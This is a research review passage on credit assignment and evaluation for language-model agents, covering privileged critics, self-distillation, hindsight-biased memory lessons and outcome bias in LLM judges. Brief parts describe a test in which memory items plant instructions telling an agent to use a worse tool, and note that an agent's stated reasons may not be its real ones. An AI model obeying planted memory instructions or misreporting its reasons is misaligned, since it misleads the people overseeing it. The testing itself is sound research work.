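### Critics that see the answer

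Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of task with three baselines: the average score of the attempts at a problem, an ordinary critic, and a privileged critic. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, the privileged critic received the correct answer. In CodeIO, where the agent predicts a program's output or input, the privileged critic received three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. In Sudoku, where the agent fills one cell per turn, it received the solved grid.

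The privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all four experiments, two of which used Reasoning Gym (one with a single attempt per puzzle, the other with eight). Its gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where a critic without the solved grid has to more or less solve the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid is still solvable. The ordinary critic did so badly on Sudoku that the plain average was a better baseline.

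These results come from two or three repeats per experiment with one small model, and they measure reward during training, not performance on new problems. The critics also need extra hardware. The Sudoku runs used six machines with a critic and four without one.

The proof assumes that the agent's credit is based on the full reward the run earned. Many training methods reduce noise further by replacing part of this reward with the critic's later predictions, but then the critic's errors affect the agent's training. Venkatraman and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments. When they gave the predictions some weight in a side experiment on Reasoning Gym, the training reward rose with both kinds of critic, so a little bias may be worth accepting to reduce noise.

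In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve some of the time. Showing the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster. The score on new problems, from the American mathematics competition AIME 2025, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined.

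The critic's predictions stood in for part of the reward, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply. But the decline could have happened without any bias. Unbiased updates are meant to raise the reward on the training problems, and an agent that learns 1,460 problems faster can also start to overfit them sooner. When Qi and colleagues used about 40,300 problems instead, the reference answers sped up training and raised the AIME score. Official solutions helped a little, although they were available for only 7,300 of the problems.

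The extra information doesn't always help the agent. In a third experiment, a language model scored open-ended responses against a rubric written for each prompt. A critic that saw the rubric predicted the scores more accurately, but the agent did no better than with a critic that hadn't seen it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the difference to matter.

### Critics that see the hidden state

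In mathematics, a perfect critic would learn nothing new from the reference answer, because the problem already determines it. Other tasks have hidden facts that nobody could work out from what the agent has seen. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, studied critics that see such facts in small simulated worlds.

In one of these worlds, Heaven-Hell, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other. Only a priest elsewhere on the map can tell it which is which. The hidden state includes the positions of heaven and the agent, but not whether the agent has spoken to the priest. A critic that sees only this state must therefore make the same prediction whether or not the agent has learned where heaven is.

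Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching heaven and -1 for reaching hell. At the fork, an informed agent gets 1, and an agent that guesses gets 0 on average. If the agent is informed in half of the runs that reach the fork, the critic predicts 0.5 there in every run. Subtracting 0.5 from each run's actual reward would do no harm, because the hidden state passes the independence test. But the method Baisero and Amato examined replaces the reward still to come with the critic's next prediction. The agent then gets no credit for talking to the priest, because the critic predicts 0.5 at the fork whether or not the agent has talked to the priest.

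Baisero and Amato prove that the value of a state alone is generally not even well defined, since it depends on what the agent has learned along the way. Where it is well defined, it is still generally a biased estimate of the value the agent can expect given its history. The remedy is to show the critic the history as well. If *V*(*h*, *s*) is the expected reward given both the history *h* and the state *s*, then

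*V*(*h*) = average of *V*(*h*, *s*) over the states that are possible given *h*

so on average the extra knowledge cancels out. They tested this on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs per method. The critic with only the state was competitive on one task and failed or settled for worse behaviour on the rest. On both versions of Heaven-Hell, only the agent whose critic saw the history and the state learned to solve the task. A critic with only the history failed there too, so the hidden state was a real help once the critic could combine it with what the agent knew.

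*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to any signal that depends on the hidden state, as long as the critic also sees the history and its values are accurate. The signal can even be the move that an all-knowing expert would make. An agent that copied this expert would never learn to ask for information, as in the tiger problem, but this doesn't happen when the critic uses the expert's move only to predict the agent's reward.

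### The agent as its own teacher

Self-distillation can use comments on a finished attempt and indicate what the agent should have written instead, neither of which a baseline can do. The agent, called the student, first attempts a problem unaided. The developer then gives the problem to a copy of the same model, called the teacher, along with a correct solution or feedback on the attempt. The teacher processes the student's attempt token by token rather than writing a new answer, and at each point the training program records the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

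Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = ∑ KL( *p*(next token | *h*) ‖ *p*(next token | *h*, *c*) )

The sum runs over the tokens of the attempt, and *c* is the solution or feedback given only to the teacher. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher.

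Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that this amounts to giving each token the credit

credit = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.30 at some point and the teacher gives it 0.05, the credit is log(0.05/0.30), or about −1.8, and training makes the word less likely there. In one of the paper's examples, the student had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. It did so, then received feedback that *n* should not be included. With this feedback in view, the teacher disagreed with only the few tokens where the code needed to change.

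A baseline subtracts the same amount whichever token comes next, so it cancels out on average. The teacher's credit varies by token, so it determines which token the agent comes to prefer. As Venkatraman and colleagues note, self-distillation therefore changes which behaviour is optimal, and a teacher that relies heavily on the solution may favour reasoning the student could not produce from what it can see.

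A student working on a hard counting problem might write "maybe I should check a small case first". This is sensible because the student doesn't know whether its formula is right. The teacher has read the solution and doesn't need the check, so it is likely to give these words a low probability. On a problem that it practises repeatedly, the student can learn to skip the check and still be right. On a new problem, it is as confident as the teacher but hasn't seen the solution.

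Hübotter and colleagues nevertheless report good results with self-distillation. Their teacher was given any error messages and, if there was one, a successful attempt by the student at the same question. On questions in four sciences and on tool use, the method reached 70.2% accuracy overall, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, a standard method that rewards only final results.

After five hours of training, self-distillation was ahead of GRPO in seven of ten cases. Its largest lead was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with self-distillation and 57.5% with GRPO. It was behind in biology with both models tested. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Its responses were also up to 11 times shorter, which Hübotter and colleagues take as a sign that good reasoning need not be wordy.

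### Fewer expressions of doubt

In mathematics, shorter responses were a warning sign. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing a solution changes a model's reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved only occasionally, and varied what it saw besides the problem. In each response, they counted occurrences of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

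| What the model saw besides the problem | Average score (%) | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter responses, but the rate also fell, from about 14 words of doubt per thousand tokens to about 5. A self-teacher passes this tendency to express less doubt on to the student. Kim and colleagues compared the two token by token and found that they differed more than average on all eight words for which the paper gives figures, and almost seven times as much as average on one form of "Hmm".

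Kim and colleagues then tested whether the loss of doubt does harm. They fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 correct ones it had written while it could see the full solution.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Correct responses written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
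| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Every response in both sets reached the right answer, so a judge that checked only final answers would have given them all full marks. But the responses in the second set depended on information that the model would not have in the test. They were also about six times shorter, so this experiment can't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of losing other useful working.

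Self-distillation on the model's own attempts had a similar effect. When the teacher was also given the full solution, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0. The score fell by 12% for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and by 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Hiding the solution's reasoning from the teacher reduced these drops but did not eliminate them.

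In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The two digits in each column must therefore add up to 9, and the three digits in the top row must add up to 8. The self-distilled model derived both conditions but didn't apply the second when counting, and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO applied both, checked several examples, and gave the correct answer, 45. Expressing doubt might have helped the self-distilled model catch its mistake, though a single example is weak evidence.

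For stronger evidence, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and penalized the ten words, even in correct solutions. Its responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. Losing these words may therefore account for part of the damage from self-distillation. However, the penalty is imprecise because it also discourages uses of "check" or "likely" that don't express doubt.

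An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), used no hidden solution. The group told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct responses. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The test has only 30 problems, so these are drops from four correct answers to two and from five to one, and the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

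Some expressions of doubt are not useful. Qwen3-8B's output in thinking mode contained even more expressions of doubt than the DeepSeek model's, and GRPO reduced them without much effect on its scores. Self-distillation reduced them further, and the scores fell.

Telling the teacher to be less certain barely helped. Kim and colleagues asked it to solve the problem from scratch, in full detail and with as much uncertainty as possible, with the solution still in view. It then used 31.4 words of doubt per response, up from 8.8 but far below the 182.5 of an unaided model. In the formula Camerer and colleagues used for the curse of knowledge, this gives a *w* of about 0.87, where 1 means that the informed party sets none of its knowledge aside. Students trained with this teacher still got much worse at mathematics.

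Updating the teacher along with the student made the problem worse, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which trains the student to be more confident still. Even a teacher that was updated slowly toward the student caused larger losses than one that stayed fixed at the starting model.

### Familiar problems and new ones

Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Hübotter and colleagues to differences in how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The model was trained and tested on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, although the final test included test cases it had not seen. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the model was tested on problems outside that set.

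To check this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with much shorter responses. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On problems outside the training set, scores dropped most after training on the fewest problems, and even training on the full set left the model below its starting score.

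The gains that Hübotter and colleagues found are therefore real for tasks that resemble the training tasks. A company whose agent fills in the same few forms every day may want this kind of short, confident response. But the gains are weak evidence that the agent will reason better about unfamiliar tasks.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in mathematics from self-distillation in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with the starting model as a fixed teacher. Kim and colleagues note that thinking mode was on for the teacher but off for the student. The student could therefore have learned to reason at greater length, which it might also have learned from a teacher without the solution. When they repeated the method with Qwen3-1.7B, scores rose at first and then steadily declined. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, scores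 declined from the start.

Factors other than the hidden solution may also contribute to these problems. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran controlled experiments in mathematics and programming with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation improved reasoning only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, responses grew longer without any benefit, or the models got worse and in some cases collapsed. The teacher's scores depended not only on the content of the solution but also on the whole text the teacher had read and on whether it reasoned in the same mode as the student. The scores also did not predict how well the student would do afterwards, so growing agreement with the teacher does not show that the student's reasoning has improved.

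## Lessons written after a lucky or unlucky result

Self-distillation stores what the teacher knew in the agent's parameters. Many agents also learn without training, by writing a note about a finished run and reading it before the next one. The model that writes the note judges the agent's decision knowing how the run ended. If a sound decision failed through bad luck, the model may advise against repeating it, and the agent will read that advice before later runs.

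In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki tested whether this happens with 11 current language models. The models wrote their notes under slightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that turns past runs into short memory items. It uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The failure instruction tells the model to think about why the run failed and propose ways to prevent similar failures, so it presupposes that something was wrong with the run.

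### A good choice with a bad result

Each of the 256 synthetic worlds in the experiment has a routine task, such as exporting the night's sales records, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. A log shows each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse tool in 50 to 70%. The gap is always wide enough that the better tool remains the better choice after one more failure. In half of the worlds, the log also includes a note that failures are independent, one-off events.

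In the scripted previous run, an agent read the log, called one of the tools, and got either a success or a temporary error. The two versions of the run differed only in this result, which the experiment assigned. A model then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model, called the reader, saw the log, the result of the previous run, and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same run with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task.

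The reader already has the evidence behind the lesson, so the lesson adds none. An ideal reader who knew this would choose the same tool with or without the lesson. The table shows how often the readers chose the worse tool, averaged over the 11 models.

| Tool in the previous run | Result | Irrelevant fact (%) | Lesson from this result (%) | Lesson from the opposite result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
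| Better | Success | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better | Failure | 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Worse | Success | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Worse | Failure | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for readers with an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts any effect that the reported result has without a lesson:

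interaction = (rate after failure − rate after success, with the lesson) − (rate after failure − rate after success, with the irrelevant fact)

For the better tool, this measure is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. Nakayashiki published the protocol and the analysis code before the main run, so he could not have picked it after seeing the results.

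Some of these switches may be reasonable. The interaction was +0.042 in the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent and +0.181 in the rest. Without that statement, a reader could take the failure as a sign that the tool is currently broken, so only the +0.042 measures clear errors. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Assuming a broken tool always fails, switching makes sense there only if the reader puts the chance that the better tool is still broken above about 28%. That is a lot to infer from one temporary error, since the prompt described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months.

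Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect (interaction +0.002, interval −0.001 to 0.005). Baron and Hershey's students, however, gave undeserved credit for lucky wins as well as undeserved blame for losses. One possible reason for the difference is that the log contains evidence against the worse tool, whatever is in the lesson. Another is that ReasoningBank's instruction for successes doesn't include a question about what went wrong. In the scripts, the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one, which may also affect the comparison between good and bad luck.

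### How a lesson misleads its reader

In a world where the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the lesson that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but the model that read the lesson applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked the worse tool, even though failures were independent according to the log. With an irrelevant fact in memory, the same model chose the better tool and explained that the earlier failure didn't affect the new run.

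After the same kind of failure, Claude Opus 5.5 instead advised keeping the tool, noting that a tool that succeeds about 88% of the time should fail roughly once in eight runs. It judged the decision by what the agent knew at the time, even though the instruction was to explain why the run failed.

The Qwen example shows that a lesson can cause harm even when it contains no criticism of the original decision. The writer may have turned bad luck into advice against a tool, or the reader may have used a recovery step in the wrong situation, and the experiment doesn't separate these errors. Readers who saw the failure lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the lesson had its effect in combination with news of the failure. A memory item that only repeated that news might have had some effect too, but the experiment didn't include one.

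The models differed greatly. The next table shows how often they chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, first with ReasoningBank's instruction and then with two changes to it.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson (%) | With a note on sound decisions (%) | One instruction for both results (%) | Irrelevant fact instead of a lesson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
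| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

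Each model read its own lessons, so a model that rarely chose the worse tool could be writing good lessons or ignoring bad ones. Whether a lesson mentioned the worse tool poorly predicted whether the model would choose it. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned that tool in 67% of its failure lessons and never chose it afterwards, while Grok 4.7 mentioned it in none and chose it in 10.5% of runs.

Resistance to planted instructions did not predict resistance to misleading lessons either. Some readers were given a memory item that told them to use the worse tool, without a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, yet the lessons misled both. A developer who tests an agent's memory only against planted instructions would therefore miss this problem.

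### Asking the writer a different question

The first change adds three sentences to ReasoningBank's instruction. They tell the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result, not to treat a single result as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. On average, this cut the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The effect ranged from complete success with Gemini 3.8 Flash to no detectable benefit with Mistral Large 4.

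The second change is to use the same instruction after successes and failures, and to invite the writer to say so if nothing about the task needs to change. This lowered the average to 3.1%. Nakayashiki tested the two parts only together, so the improvement could come from no longer demanding an explanation of the failure, from explicitly allowing the writer to change nothing, or from both. It doesn't come from hiding information, because the writer still sees the result.

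Neither change has been tested on a case where the agent should learn from a failure. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so a writer that always recommended no change would have done perfectly. If a tool had really broken, the same writer would have kept sending the agent back to it.

The practical harm is also uncertain. In the sample world with 202 and 145 successes, choosing the worse tool lowers the chance of success by about 24 percentage points. An extra 11.2% of such choices would lower the average chance of success on the run after an unlucky failure by just under three points. A real agent may read many lessons and write new ones based on them, so the loss could grow, or later lessons could correct it. The experiment involves one lesson, read once, before a choice that nobody carried out. It can't show how often real agents face such a choice. A reader without the full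 log might also rely more on the lesson. The study has not been repeated, and language models did most of the design and review work under Nakayashiki's direction.

### Language models as judges of negligence

Nakayashiki measures what a model does after reading a lesson, while *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) measures the model's judgment directly. The paper repeats two experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń on a story whose main character takes a risk that either causes harm or doesn't. The models rated how likely the harm had been, how much reason the character had to expect that it wouldn't happen, whether the character was reckless or negligent, and how much blame and punishment the character deserved. Negligence is close to what a fair judge of an agent has to assess, because it concerns whether someone acted reasonably given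 what they could know.

In the first experiment, each model first estimated the probabilities. It then received one of the two results, with its earlier estimates still in context, and gave its ratings. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b rated every item differently depending on the result. Gemini Pro's ratings differed only for the two probabilities, but it gave just 28 valid responses out of 100.

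Almeida and colleagues expressed the size of these shifts as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the two average ratings / standard deviation of the ratings

The largest *d* for people on any item was 0.83, while the significant effects in the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of this gap arises because the models' answers varied less than people's, and a smaller standard deviation makes *d* larger. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so the same difference in ratings would give the models a *d* nearly twice as large. That difference in *d* is too small to explain the biggest effects.

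In the second experiment, each model saw both endings before it rated either. GPT-4 no longer distinguished between them on probability, recklessness or negligence, and it put the probability of harm at 50% in all 99 valid trials. It still assigned more blame and punishment when harm occurred. That is less clearly a mistake, since people can reasonably disagree about whether punishment should depend on harm.

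Showing both endings did not reliably fix the bias, however. Claude 2.1's effect for negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, which is still large, while its effect for blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, most effects increased. These four models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the bias in current judges. They do suggest a simple test for a new judge, which is to give it the same decision with a good and a bad ending in separate sessions and compare the scores.

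### Clinical records with the future included

Medicine offers a similar test, because a patient's record usually includes what happened after each decision. Nakayashiki, Matsuura and colleagues found in 2026 that language models' judgments shift when the models are given complete clinical timelines.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports such a shift in the errors of AI systems making decisions at set points in a patient's care. The systems received either the evidence available by each point or the complete record. With the complete record, 1,622 of 5,700 failure labels marked claims that the evidence at the time didn't support, compared with 627 of 4,321 when evidence was released step by step. These unsupported claims account for most of the additional labels. Each item of evidence has a random four-character code, so a system that cites a later item's code has certainly used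 that item. The count of such citations is a minimum, because a system can also use later evidence without citing it. These systems were making clinical decisions rather than grading them, but a judge that reads a whole trajectory also has to set later entries aside.

Deleting the result from a record may not remove its influence. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four language models chose the right diagnosis group out of 50 for 25.4% of patients when they read a reconstruction of what was on record at arrival. They were right for 39.7% when they read a benchmark-style summary, which a language model writes from notes made after the diagnosis. They were right for 45.3% when they read the history from the discharge notes.

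Removing the names of diagnoses from all the texts left these gaps unchanged. An author who knows the answer can select the symptoms that point to it, and those symptoms remain after the name is removed. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lack the conversation in which a doctor would have asked about symptoms. Still, a judge that reads a summary of an agent's run may learn the ending from the choice of details if the writer knew it, so it is safer to show the judge the original log, cut off at the decision.

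### When a failure is evidence of a bad decision

Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), argues that courts are too quick to ignore a decision's result when they judge the decision. Bad decisions tend to produce worse results than good ones, so a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. The evidence is stronger when bad decisions lead to that result much more often than good ones do.

Suppose a good choice fails 10% of the time and a bad one 40%, and a judge who cannot see the choice considers both equally likely. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

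P(bad choice | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

After a success, the probability of a bad choice falls to 0.4, so this judge would be wrong to disregard the result. But the probability also depends on how often the agent chooses badly. If only 10% of its choices are bad, a failure raises the probability of a bad choice to about 0.31, so a judge that assumes every failure came from a bad choice will be wrong about most of this agent's failures.

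Now suppose the judge can see which tool the agent chose and the log on which it based the choice, and can work out from them that the choice was good. The probability of a bad choice is then 0 before the result arrives, and Bayes' rule leaves it there:

P(bad choice | failure, choice and grounds) = (0 × 0.4) / (0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1) = 0

The failure was simply one of the 10% that good choices produce. Lowering the score because of it would be outcome bias.

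One of Wittlin's examples, the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*, depends on this distinction. A police officer stopped a car whose passenger matched the description of a robber. When the driver reached into his coat, the officer shot him dead. The driver had no weapon. The officer described a quick movement, as if the driver were reaching for a gun, but other witnesses disputed this. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

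The majority was right that the officer's decision has to be judged on what he could see. But the jury didn't know what he could see, and an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun. If an undisputed recording had shown exactly what the officer saw, the jury would have learned nothing more about the movement from the fact that the man was unarmed. Wittlin also cites the legal scholar Sanchirico's argument that results are useful evidence when the decision-maker may not fully reveal what they knew. The same holds for an AI agent whose record lists its actions but not its reasons, or whose stated reasons may not be the real ones.

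A judge that can't evaluate the grounds for a decision needs more than to see them. If it reads a patient's notes without knowing how often an operation kills, it can still learn something from the patient's death. Similarly, Krumdick and colleagues found that reference answers help most on questions the judge cannot solve. The judge's lack of knowledge is a reason to give it the missing odds, as Baron and Hershey gave their students, before relying on the result.

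A judge that sees only results and reports the probability of a bad choice gives good choices an average of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and bad ones 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. The ranking is right on average, so training on many different cases would still favour good choices, but the signal is weak. A judge that can see and evaluate the grounds gives 0 to every good choice and 1 to every bad one, which is a much stronger signal.

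The agent can also learn about its tools from a result that doesn't change the verdict on its decision. In Nakayashiki's sample world, one more failure would move the better tool's record from 202 successes in 240 runs to 202 in 241, lowering its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. But three failures in a row would give the agent good reason to suspect a fault and try the other tool, because this would happen only about 0.4% of the time if the tool still worked as before and its failures were independent.

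## What changes when a judge of coding agents is told the result

Wittlin's argument implies that a judge that cannot fully evaluate an agent's work should learn something from the result. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge of coding agents gains from knowing the result. They varied only what the judge saw, keeping the agents' runs, the judge and the scoring instructions the same.

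The agents wrote regression tests, short programs that should fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. Each agent got a description of a bug and a copy of the Python project that still contained it. The agent could read files and try out draft tests on the faulty code, but it couldn't see the fix. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, completed 1,255 runs on 158 tasks from seven projects.

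Yan and colleagues ran each submitted test once on the faulty code and recorded whether it failed, passed or didn't run. A developer could get the same result before a fix exists. A test then counted as successful if it passed with the real fix in place, passed again in a repeat run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agents nor the judge saw this second set of results. In 722 runs the agent's test failed on the faulty code, as it should, but only 208 of these tests succeeded. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. The remaining 533 runs could not succeed by definition.

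The main judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each run from 1 to 5 on five scales, including how specific the test was and how well the agent recovered from mistakes. Its instructions were to rate the quality of the work, not to predict success. Yan and colleagues then compared its average ratings with the hidden results using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run is rated higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

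| What the judge saw | AUC | Change from the trajectory alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory alone | 0.728 | – |
| Trajectory and reference patch (the real fix) | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| Trajectory and verdict on the submitted test | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| Trajectory without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

Only leaking the verdict to the judge made a clear difference. Yan and colleagues had expected leaking the patch to be more dangerous, because a judge can check a test against the patch.

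### Why the gain is not insight

A developer who runs the submitted test already has the verdict, so the judge is useful only if it adds something else. Yan and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that predicted success from the verdict and the resources the run used, such as the number of tokens and turns, with an AUC of 0.826. When they added each judge's scores to this model, the judge that knew the verdict lost almost all of its large lead over the judge that saw only the trajectory. Its scores raised the AUC by 0.056, compared with 0.050 for the other judge's scores.

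Yan and colleagues therefore describe the gain as a re-encoding of the verdict, meaning that the judge's scores repeat the verdict it was given. In a stricter check, they added the trajectory-only scores to the model and let the effect of those scores vary with the verdict. The scores from the judge that knew the verdict then made no additional contribution distinguishable from zero.

A simple calculation from the published figures supports the same conclusion. The 533 runs that could not succeed rank lowest, and the other 722 are split by whether their trajectory-only score was above or below the median. The success rate was 42.0% in the higher group and 17.2% in the lower one. Ranking the runs by these three groups alone gives an AUC of about 0.83, the same as the judge that knew the verdict. So in this case, a developer can keep the verdict from the judge and combine it with the judge's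 score afterwards without lowering the AUC.

How much the judge added beyond the verdict and the cost depended on its size. Judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68 on the trajectory alone, and none added a measurable amount. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.700, but it still added nothing measurable. In a second model family, Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter judge added 0.049 and the two smaller ones added almost nothing. A program that counts things such as files read and tests run could replace much of even Qwen3-32B's contribution. Once eight such counts were included, Qwen3-32B added only 0.020, with an interval that just contained zero.

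The judge's size also affected how much it needed the tool outputs. Hiding them made no clear difference to Qwen3-32B, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's AUC by about 0.05. A judge that does equally well without them may be relying on the agent's own account of its work, so it is not necessarily reliable.

### Sound work with a bad result

The 0.103 gain in AUC could include some outcome bias, because the experiment measures how well scores predict success and doesn't test whether the judge marks down sound work that was unlucky. Suppose two agents work equally carefully and one fails through bad luck. A judge that gives the unlucky agent a lower score because it failed will have a higher AUC, even though the two agents worked equally well.

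Separating the two would require comparing the scores of equally sound runs with different verdicts. The paper and its appendices don't report this comparison. The closest they come is a set of 46 pairs of runs in which the same agent did the same task and got the same verdict, but only one run succeeded. The judge that saw only the trajectory scored the successful run higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. This suggests it can recognize some differences in the work, but the pairs don't show how it would score a sound run if it knew the run had failed.

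The verdict is also an unusual kind of result, because the agent could have learned it by running its test on the faulty code. Submitting a test without this check is usually an avoidable mistake, so a judge that lowers the score for it may well be fair. A better experiment on outcome bias would tell the judge whether the test passed with the real fix, which the agent could not check.

The exact figures may not carry over to other settings. All the agents and judges were small, open models, and the main ones ran in a compressed form. Two projects, SymPy and xarray, account for 190 of the 208 successes, and two others had none. The judge's scores also helped mostly on the weakest agent's runs, where they added 0.110 to the AUC. For the other two agents, the contribution was too small to distinguish from zero.

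### The source and the reference

A judge can lack material the agent had when it wrote its answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by researchers at the company Hosho, tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document the agent had. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors they flagged and the share of correct claims they did not flag, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

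A reference answer had a very different effect. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in sentences from news summaries. It saw the article, a summary written by a person, both or neither:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80 |
| Article | 0.769 | 31 |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85 |
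| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70 |

A summary can be faithful to the article and still mention facts that the reference leaves out. The judge seems to have treated such facts as unsupported, even when it also had the article. Judges make a similar mistake in answer grading when they reject valid answers that differ from the reference. On questions with a single correct answer, giving the judge the reference along with the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.051.

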